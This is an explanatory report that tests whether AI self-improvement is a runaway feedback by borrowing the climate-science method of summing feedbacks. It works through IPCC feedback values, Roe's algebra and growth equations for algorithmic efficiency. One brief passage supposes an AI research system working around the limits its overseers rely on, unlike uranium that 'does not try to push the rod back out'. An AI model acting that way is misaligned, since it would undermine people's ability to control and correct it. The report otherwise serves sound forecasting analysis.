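# Is AI self-improvement a runaway feedback? A test using the climate-science method of adding up feedbacks

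## Why a positive feedback need not run away

Recursive self-improvement occurs when AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems. When an AI model helps its developers write training code or run experiments, the next model arrives sooner or turns out better, and can then help more. This is a positive feedback, in which part of a process's output returns as an input and pushes the process further in the same direction. Some people conclude from this loop alone that progress in AI must explode. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a modern version of the claim, that systems able to automate all of AI research "would trigger a runaway feedback loop".

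A process can contribute to its own improvement without running away. The blog essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that teachers learn from other teachers, and better chips run the software engineers use to design the next chips, yet neither schooling nor chip design has improved without restraint. Climate scientists face a similar problem, because warming causes changes that cause more warming. To find out whether those changes only increase the warming or make it unstoppable, they express every feedback in the same units, add the feedbacks to the response that opposes the warming, and determine the outcome from the total. The same method can be tried on AI research.

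Authors disagree about how much automation the term "recursive self-improvement" requires. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, applies it whether AI does a small part of the research or all of it, and whether the gains die out or run away. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses it only for full automation. Ord's broader definition is more useful for measuring a feedback, because the feedback already has some strength while people still do part of the work.

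### The step that Good left out

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

Good's premises cover one round, in which a machine builds a better machine. Ord observes that the rest of the argument depends on an implicit idea that the process can be repeated, with the second machine building a third and so on. Repetition is still not enough, because the improvements could shrink from one round to the next. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) names the missing assumption the "proportionality thesis", which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate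 increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine that beats its maker by some margin can build a successor that beats it by at least the same margin.

Chalmers also described how the assumption might fail. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine would still be better than its maker, as Good supposed, and the sequence would never stop. But even with compounding, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. The assumption could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers.

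*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sets out several arguments for and against the proportionality thesis. One argument against it is that many problems in computer science demand exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, so a machine that used its own work to improve itself would get quickly diminishing returns. One argument for it is that human evolution does not seem to have needed exponentially more effort for each advance. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, for example, did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Humans also could not use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves faster neurons, whereas an AI system could improve its own hardware and algorithms. Yudkowsky concedes that the evolutionary argument is greatly oversimplified. It is also indirect, since natural selection produced human brains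 without any help from the brains it was improving. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues more generally that the case for an explosion rests on growth assumptions with too little support. The dispute lacks a measurement of how much each improvement adds to the next round of improvement.

### What the returned fraction decides

Suppose that some improvement gives AI research an initial gain of 1, and that each gain leads to another half as large in the next round. The gains are then 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. They never reach zero, but their sum approaches 2 without exceeding it. Since each later gain is half the one before it, the later gains together make up half of the total. The first gain, which is 1, must be the other half, so the total is 2.

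If the first push has size 1 and each round returns nine tenths of the one before, the returns make up nine tenths of the total. The first push is the remaining tenth, so the total is 10. For any returned fraction below 1, the total is 1 divided by 1 minus that fraction. If each round returns all of the one before, every round adds another 1, so the sum grows for as long as the rounds continue and has no finite limit.

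| Fraction returned each round | Total after 3 returns | Total after 10 returns | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.44 | 6.86 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 11 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 4.64 | 18.53 | no limit |

If the returned fraction is below 0, the response is damped, or smaller than the original push, because each round partly undoes the one before. If the fraction is between 0 and 1, the response is amplified but bounded. If it is 1 or above, the feedback runs away, and the response to a small push keeps growing, with no further pushing, until something outside the model stops it. Good had only this last case in mind, although the feedback is also positive when the fraction is between 0 and 1.

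Earth's climate is an example of the bounded case. Warming melts ice, the dark ocean this exposes absorbs more sunlight, and the extra heat melts more ice. In *Don't panic*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler puts the combined fraction for the major feedbacks between 0.5 and 0.75, which is strongly positive but still stable. He adds that even a true runaway ends, since the ice feedback stops once all the ice is gone. "Runaway" therefore means that the limit has to come from something other than the feedback, not that anything becomes infinite.

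Yudkowsky uses an older physical case, the first self-sustaining human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in small steps. After each step, the neutron level rose and then flattened out. After one more pull of twelve inches, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. The average at that point was 1.0006. The same kind of process produced both the bounded rises and the runaway one.

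Speed is a poor guide to which case applies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that more money, researchers or computing can make progress rapid while the feedback stays below the threshold, and that a process just above the threshold may at first grow too slowly to tell apart from ordinary acceleration. In the table, too, the rows for 0.9 and 1.1 still look much alike after three returns. A sudden jump is also ambiguous, because handing research over to AI brings an initial speed-up in any case, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). Progress then slows again if the loop is too weak, and keeps accelerating only if doubling the inputs to the loop more than doubles the output.

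### What AI research uses, and why it gets harder

Those inputs are more varied than Good's picture of one machine designing another. AI research needs people to choose problems, write code and judge results. It also needs data for models to learn from, and computing power, which the field calls compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides compute into experimental compute for trying out ideas, training compute for building the model itself, and inference compute for running finished models. When those finished models do research, inference compute supplies the AI labour. Experiments take a large share of research compute. By one estimate cited in the paper, final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A laboratory that doubles its AI labour without adding chips may therefore find that its new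 AI researchers have to wait to run their experiments, which would weaken the feedback.

Much of the research aims to improve algorithmic efficiency, which economists write as *A*. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that halves the compute doubles *A*. Cunningham and colleagues give a gain of 700 times between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year, on one simple measure, the compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text.

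Economists use elasticities to compare such different inputs. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If the elasticity of research progress with respect to the number of researchers is 0.5, one per cent more researchers increases progress by about half a per cent, and doubling the number of researchers increases it by about 41 per cent. Because elasticities have no units, we can add an effect that works through people to one that works through chips.

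Progress also makes further progress harder. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that in fields from agriculture to computer hardware and drug development, keeping progress at the same rate has taken more and more research labour. Researchers find the easy ideas first and have to work harder for each later one. Ord calls this "fishing-out" and separates it from a "stepping-on-toes" effect, in which people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Both can be called diminishing returns, but duplication depends on how many researchers are working now, while fishing-out depends on how much researchers have already found. Fishing-out therefore grows with progress, and a pause in hiring does not reduce it.

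AI self-improvement could still run away despite diminishing returns, because a gain in efficiency can enlarge the research workforce by letting the same chips run more AI researchers. In most other fields, the supply of researchers grows slowly, and better products do little to increase it. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all of the research, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The outcome depends on whether this workforce growth is stronger than the diminishing returns.

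The feedback loop already exists. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and the AI Security Institute describes AI agents that run experiments and repair research infrastructure while people still set the priorities. Wen's survey of the technical literature, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), finds that systems can retain useful changes and sometimes improve how they make further changes, but that studies have not yet shown that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

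### The steps of the test

Researchers have already compared the two sides of this balance. Burtsev divides the gain that returns through AI's help by the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the result a "reproduction number", with a threshold at 1. Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related condition from elasticities. Neither work uses the climate method, and a short search of the web and of preprints found no published calculation that does, though it could easily have missed one. The climate method is an analogy here, and it could fail at any of the calculation's eight steps. No law fixes how hard the next idea in AI will be to find in the way that physics fixes how a warmer planet radiates heat.

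1. Choose the response, meaning the quantity whose growth is in question. For the climate it is surface temperature. For AI it could be algorithmic efficiency or a score on some scale of capability, and the choice matters: Chalmers warned that an argument for an explosion on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure.

2. Choose the restoring term, the response that opposes a change before any feedback enters the sum. A warmer planet radiates more heat to space. In research, the matching candidate is that ideas get harder to find.

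3. List the loops through which a gain in AI can return to AI research. Better software is one. Better chips, or more money to buy chips, are others.

4. Combine the loops without counting any effect twice. An effect that passes through several stages is only as strong as the product of those stages, so a weak link anywhere weakens the whole loop.

5. Estimate each term from data, in the same units.

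6. Allow for error. Close to the threshold a small mistake has large consequences: a returned fraction of 0.90 gives a total of 10, and 0.95 gives 20.

7. Allow for delay. The Chicago pile doubled every two minutes only because a small share of its neutrons arrived late. With the same multiplication number and no late neutrons, Yudkowsky notes, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI research the delay includes the months that developers need to train a new model.

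8. Ask whether the terms will hold while the process runs. Fermi could rely on the absorbing rod because, as Yudkowsky remarks, a heap of uranium bricks does not try to push the rod back out. An AI research system might find a way around a shortage of data or experimental compute, and a sum made before it did so would no longer describe it.

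## How climate scientists add up feedbacks

In the standard climate calculation, scientists work out how much the Earth's surface would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level until the climate settled. This warming is called the equilibrium climate sensitivity. The extra gas makes it harder for heat to escape to space, so at first the planet absorbs more energy than it gives off. This initial imbalance is called the forcing. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) put it at 3.93 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

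The forcing includes some changes in clouds and air temperature that the gas causes whether or not the surface warms. A change counts as a feedback only if surface warming causes it. Cloud changes therefore appear in both the forcing and the feedbacks, and scientists have to separate them to avoid counting the same effect twice.

### From a push to a settled response

Engineers used the mathematics of feedback before climate scientists did. Harold Black conceived the abstract idea of a feedback in 1927, while trying to cancel distortion in telephone relay systems. Some of its consequences were so counterintuitive that he waited more than nine years for his patent. *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red* (Roe, 2009) applies the same algebra to the climate.

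The derivation begins with a reference system, which is the planet without any feedbacks. In this simple planet only the temperature can respond to the forcing. The surface warms until it radiates enough extra heat to restore the balance. If F is the forcing and s is the warming that each extra watt per square metre produces, the reference warming is

ΔT₀ = s × F

Climate models put s at about 0.31 °C, so a forcing of 3.93 watts gives 1.2 °C.

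Now add one feedback. Roe assumes that the extra push it returns is proportional to the warming, so that each degree adds c watts per square metre to the forcing. The planet responds to the larger push just as it did to the original one:

ΔT = s × (F + c × ΔT)

The warming now appears on both sides, because it is partly its own cause. Collecting the ΔT terms on the left gives

ΔT = s × F / (1 − c × s)

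Roe calls the product c × s the feedback factor, f. Dividing the warming with the feedback by the warming without it gives the gain:

G = 1 / (1 − f)

This is the same rule as for returned fractions, with f as the fraction and G as the final total. But the derivation here compares the climate before the push with the climate after everything has settled, without following the feedback round by round or considering how long it takes to settle.

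If there are several feedbacks, each adds its own c to the push, and their factors add up, so f = f₁ + f₂ + f₃ and so on. The value of s stays the same, as Roe emphasizes. Feedbacks increase the number of watts the planet receives, not how much it warms for each watt.

The inverse of s is the strength of the restoring term. Since 1 divided by 0.31 is about 3.2, each degree of warming makes the planet lose about 3.2 more watts per square metre. The feedback factor therefore compares the energy that the feedbacks return per degree of warming with the extra energy that the planet loses per degree.

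### Why the formula has no meaning at 1 or above

The derivation assumes that the climate reaches a new balance, which it never does if the feedbacks return as much energy per degree of warming as the planet loses. In that case the formula divides 1 by 0. The original imbalance of 3.93 watts remains however warm the surface gets, so the temperature keeps rising.

When f is above 1, the formula no longer gives the correct warming. If f is 1.5, for example, G is −2, which would mean that heating the planet cools it by twice the reference warming. The energy flows would balance at that colder temperature, but the planet is warming away from it. Each further degree of warming increases the imbalance, so the warming speeds up.

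The equation also leaves out whatever process eventually stops the runaway, so an f of 1 or more shows that a runaway begins but not where it ends.

### The terms and how scientists measure them

The restoring term in climate science is the **Planck response**, the extra heat that a planet radiates as it warms. A planet with no atmosphere at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), roughly the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space, would lose about 3.8 more watts per square metre for each degree of warming. The Earth's atmosphere absorbs some of the outgoing heat, and Forster and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 3.22.

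**Water vapour** is a greenhouse gas, and warmer air holds more of it, so warming increases the heat trapped. The **lapse rate**, the fall in temperature with height, partly offsets this. In the tropics the upper air warms more than the surface, so more heat escapes to space. Scientists usually combine the two feedbacks because climate models with a strong water-vapour feedback tend to have a strong offset as well. Estimates of each feedback vary by about 0.20 watts (one standard deviation), but estimates of their sum vary by only 0.10.

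**Surface albedo** is the share of sunlight that land, sea and ice reflect. The ice feedback and the loss of seasonal snow both act through it. The atmosphere weakens this effect by about two thirds because it absorbs and scatters part of the light.

**Clouds** cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat, so the net effect depends on which clouds change. As the surface warms, high clouds rise and trap more heat, while low clouds over subtropical oceans shrink and reflect less sunlight. Forster and colleagues estimated seven such effects separately and added them to get the cloud term. The estimates range from +0.22 for rising high clouds to −0.15 for a shrinking area of high cloud in the tropics.

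In the real climate all these things change together, so scientists separate their effects with a radiation calculation, a computer program that uses the planet's temperature, humidity, clouds and surface to work out the energy entering and leaving it. They change one of these fields, hold the others fixed and record how far the energy balance shifts. They then multiply that shift by how much the field changes per degree of warming, which they take from observations or climate models. Suppose, in round numbers, that 1 per cent more water vapour keeps in an extra 0.25 watts per square metre, and that a degree of warming adds 7 per cent more vapour. The water-vapour feedback would then be 7 × 0.25, or 1.75 watts per square metre per degree. The other feedbacks come out in the same unit, so scientists can add them together.

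In another version, which Roe describes, scientists run a climate model until it settles, once with the original level of carbon dioxide and once with double that level. They then take one field, such as humidity, from one run and use it in the radiation calculation for the other.

Both versions need information about a climate that has warmed. According to *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026), scientists generally take every term except the Planck response from simulations in which the warming has already happened. The paper proposes calculating these terms from the average state of the climate instead. As scientists normally use the method, then, it shows which processes produce a given amount of warming, but they still have to find out how those processes behave.

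### The sum for the Earth

These are the central values from Forster and colleagues, in watts per square metre per degree of warming (W m⁻² K⁻¹). The last column shows each feedback divided by 3.22, the strength of the restoring term.

| Term | W m⁻² K⁻¹ | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|
| Planck response | −3.22 | restoring term |
| Water vapour and lapse rate | +1.30 | 0.40 |
| Surface albedo | +0.35 | 0.11 |
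| Clouds | +0.42 | 0.13 |
| Other | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| **Net feedback** | **−1.16** | **f = 0.64** |

The "other" row hides two larger effects. Changes in vegetation add about 0.15, and changes in atmospheric chemistry and airborne particles subtract about 0.16.

The feedbacks other than the Planck response add up to 2.06. Dividing that by the size of the Planck response, 3.22, gives an f of 0.64, and 1/(1 − 0.64) gives a gain of about 2.8. The direct warming of 1.2 °C from doubled carbon dioxide therefore becomes about 3.4 °C. Dividing the forcing by the size of the net feedback, 3.93/1.16, gives the same answer in one step.

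Scientists can check this addition in climate models by also computing a model's net feedback directly, without splitting it into terms. In the generation of models that the IPCC used for this report, the sum of the separate terms differs from the direct figure by only about 0.05 on average. However, the feedbacks are not fully independent. Forster and colleagues note, for example, that losing sea ice also changes how much effect the clouds above it have. Lambert, Ceppi and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships between feedback components alter estimates of total radiative feedback*, argue that such links affect the estimated total.

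The sum also covers only the feedbacks on the list. Warming can change how much carbon dioxide the land and oceans absorb, but this feedback is missing because the calculation fixes the amount of carbon dioxide in advance. The list also omits the slow melting of the ice sheets in Greenland and Antarctica, which very likely adds to the warming over thousands of years, so 3.4 °C would not be the final figure.

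### Two signs for two questions

The Earth's feedbacks add up to +2.06 without the Planck response and to −1.16 with it. Forster and colleagues call both signs virtually certain. The signs can differ because the first sum shows whether the other feedbacks amplify warming, while the second shows whether warming runs away.

Without the Planck response, the sum of the Earth's feedbacks is positive, so they enlarge the warming. Adding the Planck response makes the sum negative, so each degree of warming reduces the remaining imbalance until the climate settles. The feedback factor f is above 0 when the sum without the Planck response is positive, and below 1 when the sum with it is negative. The table compares the Earth with two imaginary planets that have the same Planck response and receive the same forcing.

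| Sum without Planck | Net feedback | f | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | −4.22 | −0.31 | damped, 0.9 °C |
| +2.06 | −1.16 | 0.64 | amplified but bounded, 3.4 °C |
| +4.00 | +0.78 | 1.24 | runaway |

The meaning of "the feedback is positive" therefore depends on whether the sum includes the restoring term. The statement is true of both the second and third planets if the sum leaves that term out, but only of the third if the sum includes it.

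This is harder because the literature has no standard notation. Forster and colleagues count the Planck response as a negative term in the sum. *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* gives it as a positive number and subtracts it. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) uses "feedback" for the net quantity, so a strongly negative feedback means a stable planet that needs little warming to restore its balance.

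With that usage, a weaker feedback means more warming. Van Loon, Rugenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Weakening of the Global Radiative Feedback*, estimate that the net feedback has weakened from about −3 around the mid-1990s to about −2, so the amplifying feedbacks have strengthened relative to the Planck response. The team trained a neural network on climate simulations to infer the planet's heat loss from maps of surface temperature, then applied it to records up to 2025. Both values are much further from zero than −1.16, largely because they describe the uneven warming of particular thirty-year periods. Forster and colleagues explain that the western Pacific has warmed more than the eastern Pacific, which increases low cloud and cools the planet. They do not expect this pattern to last until the climate settles.

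### Feedback factors add up, but gains do not

Roe gives an example in which one feedback alone would increase a response by half and another alone would double it. Their gains are 1.5 and 2, which correspond to f values of 1/3 and 1/2. The f values add up to 5/6, so the two feedbacks together have a gain of 6. Adding the separate increases of 50 per cent and 100 per cent would wrongly give a gain of 2.5.

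The difference arises because each feedback also amplifies the warming from the other. For example, warming from extra water vapour melts more ice, and the darker surface then absorbs more heat, which puts more water vapour into the air. Multiplying the gains does not capture this either, since 1.5 times 2 is only 3.

For the Earth, the water-vapour and lapse-rate feedback acting alone would have a gain of 1.68, clouds 1.15 and surface albedo 1.12. Mistakenly adding up the separate increases would give a total gain of about 1.9 and a warming of 2.4 °C, a degree less than the correct sum gives.

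Feedbacks that seem to cancel can mislead in the same way. In another of Roe's examples, one feedback amplifies the response by 80 per cent and the other damps it by 80 per cent, so their gains are 1.8 and 0.2. Their feedback factors are 0.44 and −4, and the combined gain is only 0.22. This is almost as low as the gain from the damping feedback alone, because reducing a response to a fifth takes a much stronger feedback than increasing it by four fifths.

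Authors differ in how they use these terms. *Climate Sensitivity* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1984), an influential early comparison of climate feedbacks, uses "gain" for what this report calls the feedback factor, and vice versa, according to Roe. In its terms, the Earth would have a gain of 0.64 and a feedback factor of 2.8. A reader who took that 2.8 for f would conclude that the climate is far into a runaway. Some later authors follow the reversed usage and therefore write that gains add up and feedback factors do not. Readers can tell which usage an author has chosen by checking which quantity equals 1 when there is no feedback. This report calls that quantity the gain.

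### Why the IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C

The IPCC's best estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide is 3 °C, although its feedback values give 3.4 °C. The two differ because Forster and colleagues treat the sum of feedbacks as one of four kinds of evidence. The warming since the nineteenth century suggests 2.5 to 3.5 °C, and evidence from ancient climates suggests 3.3 to 3.4 °C. The fourth kind uses patterns across climate models that link each model's sensitivity to something scientists can observe, such as the warming since the 1970s. It gives 2.4 to 3.3 °C.

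Forster and colleagues weighed all four together and stated the result to the nearest half degree. The other evidence also helps rule out very high values, which the sum of feedbacks cannot do well alone because small errors in f have large effects when f is near 1. A warming of 3 °C corresponds to a net feedback of about −1.3 instead of −1.16, with an f of about 0.60 and a gain of about 2.5.

Newer work has mostly revised the cloud term. In *Recent Cloud Controlling Factor Analyses Indicate Higher Climate Sensitivity*, Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026) used satellite data from 2002 to 2023 to measure how high and low clouds respond to conditions such as surface temperature, humidity and wind, and applied these relationships to the conditions that climate models project for a warmer world. They estimate the cloud feedback at 0.64 (90 per cent range 0.32 to 0.96), compared with the IPCC's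 0.42.

If we put 0.64 into the sum and changed nothing else, f would rise to 0.71 and the warming to about 4.2 °C. But when Wilson Kemsley and colleagues combined their result with evidence from the historical record and ancient climates, the central estimate rose by only 0.24 °C, to 3.35 °C. Two other methods, which relied on the link between clouds and sensitivity in 16 climate models, gave 4.6 and 4.9 °C. Those 16 models tend to have high sensitivity, however, and one of the methods gave 3.7 °C when applied to a larger set of 46.

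Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Large Cloud Feedback Confirms High Climate Sensitivity*, argue for a large cloud feedback. Precise satellite measurements show that the Earth has reflected less and less sunlight over 25 years, and they attribute most of the decline to clouds responding to warming. Their argument depends on separating this feedback from the effect of cleaner air, which also makes clouds reflect less because clouds form around airborne particles. That effect is a forcing, meaning that it causes warming rather than responding to it. Hansen and Kharecha accept that cleaner air explains some of the decline but consider it the smaller part. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moderate climate sensitivity due to opposing mixed-phase cloud feedbacks*, conclude that climate sensitivity is more moderate, because they find that feedbacks in clouds containing both ice and liquid water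 work against each other.

The disagreement is about how much warming to expect, and warming would remain bounded under any of these numerical cloud estimates. The cloud term would have to reach 1.58 to bring the net feedback to zero if the other terms stayed the same. That is nearly four times the IPCC's central value and well above 0.94, the top of its very likely range.

### The choice of reference system

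Climate scientists normally take the planet with only its Planck response as the reference system, but other choices are mathematically valid. Roe gives the example of a study comparing how soil moisture and vegetation affect warming. Water vapour, clouds and ice can vary freely in the model as part of the reference system, so that only soil moisture and vegetation count as feedbacks.

Moving a term into the reference system changes both f and the gain. Suppose scientists treated the water-vapour and lapse-rate response as part of how a planet naturally sheds heat. The restoring term would then be 3.22 minus 1.30, or 1.92, and the remaining feedbacks would add up to 0.76.

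| | Planck response only | Planck, water vapour and lapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of restoring term | 3.22 | 1.92 |
| Sum of remaining feedbacks | 2.06 | 0.76 |
| Feedback factor f | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Warming without feedbacks | 1.2 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Gain | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Final warming | 3.4 °C | 3.4 °C |
| Net feedback | −1.16 | −1.16 |

Both columns describe the same planet, with the same final warming and net feedback. They differ only in which processes count as feedbacks and which count as part of the reference system. The feedbacks look weaker in the second column because the strongest one is now part of the reference system.

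If the reference system is stable, the choice of reference system cannot turn a bounded response into a runaway one, because the net feedback is the same under either choice and f is below 1 exactly when the net feedback is negative. The choice does change the value of f, so an f of 0.4 in one study and an f of 0.64 in another may describe the same system. Roe therefore warns against directly comparing feedback factors or gains that rest on different reference systems.

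## Writing the same sum for AI research

The climate calculation starts from a planet without feedbacks, so a calculation for AI has to start from research without help from AI. Economists have an equation for this. Earlier models of economic growth implied that more research would make an economy grow faster, but the record of the industrial countries did not fit. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified the models to match that record. Both *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and Cunningham and colleagues apply the resulting equation to algorithmic efficiency:

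dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency A improves, E is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is below 1 when people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A. The left side then becomes the growth rate of A, written g:

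g = δ × E^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.5, for example, a fourfold gain in efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort can produce.

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) uses computer chips as an example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a steady 35 per cent a year, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. That corresponds to a β of about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, β is about 3 if λ is 1.

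### Adding AI's contribution

AI's help enters the equation as one more factor, A^κ:

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^κ × A^(1−β)

E now stands only for outside inputs, such as people and chips. The loop strength κ is the percentage by which AI's own work speeds up research when A rises by one per cent.

The simplest case is research done entirely by AI. Chips that can run 1,000 AI researchers can run 2,000 once efficiency has doubled, so the research effort is compute multiplied by A. Raising that product to the power λ gives a factor of A^λ, so κ equals λ. Ord points out that the AI researchers in this model become more numerous but no smarter, so it describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He therefore treats the model as something of a lower bound.

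κ could also be smaller than λ, because A is based on the compute needed to train a model, while the size of the AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. In Forethought's report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that the two kinds of efficiency improve at about the same rate, but they note an exception. If researchers halve a model's size with no loss of ability, running it takes half the compute, but training it takes only a quarter, because a smaller model also needs less data. If all progress were of this kind, A would quadruple each time the workforce doubled, and κ would be half of λ. Other methods reduce the compute needed to run a model but not to train it, which pushes κ the other way. Setting κ equal to λ is a reasonable starting point, but the two could differ.

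### Growth takes the place of temperature

The climate calculation needs a response that can settle, so here the response is the growth rate of A rather than its level, which rises for as long as research continues. Three things change the growth rate.

If the outside inputs grow at rate n, they raise g by a proportion λn each year. Meanwhile A grows at rate g, which makes ideas harder to find and lowers g by a proportion β × g. The same growth in A makes AI more helpful and raises g by κ × g. Altogether,

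proportional change in g per year = λn + κ × g − β × g

The planet's energy balance has the same form: the forcing, plus the energy that the feedbacks return, minus the extra heat that the planet radiates. Without the loop, g stops changing when β × g equals λn, so it settles at

g = λn / β

which is the long-run growth rate in Jones's model. If g is above this value, ideas get harder to find faster than the extra inputs can make up for, and growth slows. If g is below it, growth speeds up. With the loop, and with κ below β, the steady rate is

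g = λn / (β − κ)

Dividing the second rate by the first gives β / (β − κ), which equals 1 / (1 − κ/β). The gain is therefore 1/(1 − f) again, with f = κ/β.

| | Climate | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing | Energy imbalance from added carbon dioxide, F | Push from growing outside inputs, λn |
| Response | Warming, ΔT | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g |
| Restoring term | Planck response, 3.22 W m⁻² K⁻¹ | Ideas getting harder to find, β |
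| Other feedbacks | Water vapour, ice, clouds: 2.06 W m⁻² K⁻¹ | AI's contribution to research, κ |
| Net feedback | −1.16 W m⁻² K⁻¹ | κ − β |
| Feedback factor f | 2.06/3.22 = 0.64 | κ/β |
| Response without feedbacks | 1.2 °C | λn/β |
| Gain | 1/(1 − f) | 1/(1 − f) |

Doubled carbon dioxide keeps forcing the climate for as long as it stays doubled, but the forcing on research lasts only while the inputs keep growing. If a laboratory doubles its chips just once, research speeds up at first, but the growth rate then drifts back to where it would have been, leaving A at a higher level.

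### A worked example

Suppose that efficiency would triple each year without the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate close to this for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. That estimate is for actual progress, which AI has already begun to assist, so tripling is only a convenient round number here.

At f = 0.5 the gain is 2, and the growth rate doubles. Efficiency then triples every six months, so it grows 9-fold (3 × 3) in a year. At f = 0.6 the gain is 2.5, and efficiency grows about 16-fold a year.

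| f | Gain | Growth of A in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9-fold |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 16-fold |
| 0.8 | 5 | 243-fold |
| 0.9 | 10 | 59,049-fold |
| 1 | none | no steady rate |

Growth takes time to reach the steady rate. If β is 1 and a loop with f = 0.5 starts while A is growing 3-fold a year, the growth rate reaches 5.2-fold a year after one year, 7.2-fold after two and 8.3-fold after three.

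At f = 1, AI's help exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research, so nothing limits the effect of the outside inputs. With β at 1 as before, the growth rate itself would triple every year. If efficiency grew 3-fold a year at the start, it would be growing 27-fold a year after one year and 19,683-fold a year after two.

A response with f below 1 is bounded in both fields, but in the climate this means that warming stops, while in AI research it means only that the growth rate stops rising. Efficiency keeps multiplying at that rate. At f = 0.9, the net feedback is negative, as the Earth's is, yet efficiency would grow by a factor of tens of thousands each year. No real process could keep that up for long, but the example shows that progress can be fast even when the net feedback is negative. Rapid change also doesn't require a strong feedback loop. As Ord notes, if AI merely made research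 ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress without changing the shape of the curve.

### What happens when the outside inputs stop growing

A software intelligence explosion, by definition, happens with physical compute and human labour fixed, so n in the equation is zero and the forcing disappears. If f is below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero, just as the Earth's temperature would return to normal if the forcing ended. But a falling growth rate does not necessarily limit how large A can become.

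The table shows how efficiency would change if it started at 1, growing 3-fold a year, with β at 1 and all outside inputs fixed.

| Time | f = 0.5 | f = 1 | f = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4 | 3 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 years | 3.3 | 5.2 | 32 |
| 1.8 years | 4.0 | 7.2 | 7,900 |
| 10 years | 42 | 59,049 | no value |

At f = 0.5, efficiency eventually grows roughly with the square of time. Each further doubling takes longer than the last, but efficiency still passes any level given enough time. At f = 1, efficiency grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. Growth accelerates by itself only when f is above 1, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

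At f = 1.5, efficiency becomes infinite after about 21.8 months. The first doubling takes 6.4 months, the next 4.5 and the one after that 3.2. Each takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the simple linear equation for temperature, warming in a climate above the threshold would speed up exponentially but remain finite at every date. In research, g grows in proportion to its own size as well as to the net feedback, so it accelerates much more sharply.

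According to Ord, the equation must stop being accurate before the date at which it makes A infinite. Whether A becomes infinite also depends on the equation's exact form. If the rate of improvement were proportional to A × log A, instead of to A raised to a power above 1, growth would accelerate forever but A would be finite at every date. An f above 1 is therefore stronger evidence for acceleration than for efficiency approaching infinity by a particular date.

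### Two published ratios with the same form

Forethought's report tests for a software intelligence explosion with a parameter r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In Jones's equation, r equals λ/β because doubling the effort offsets the difficulty added by λ/β doublings of A. When AI does all the research and κ equals λ, r is the feedback factor.

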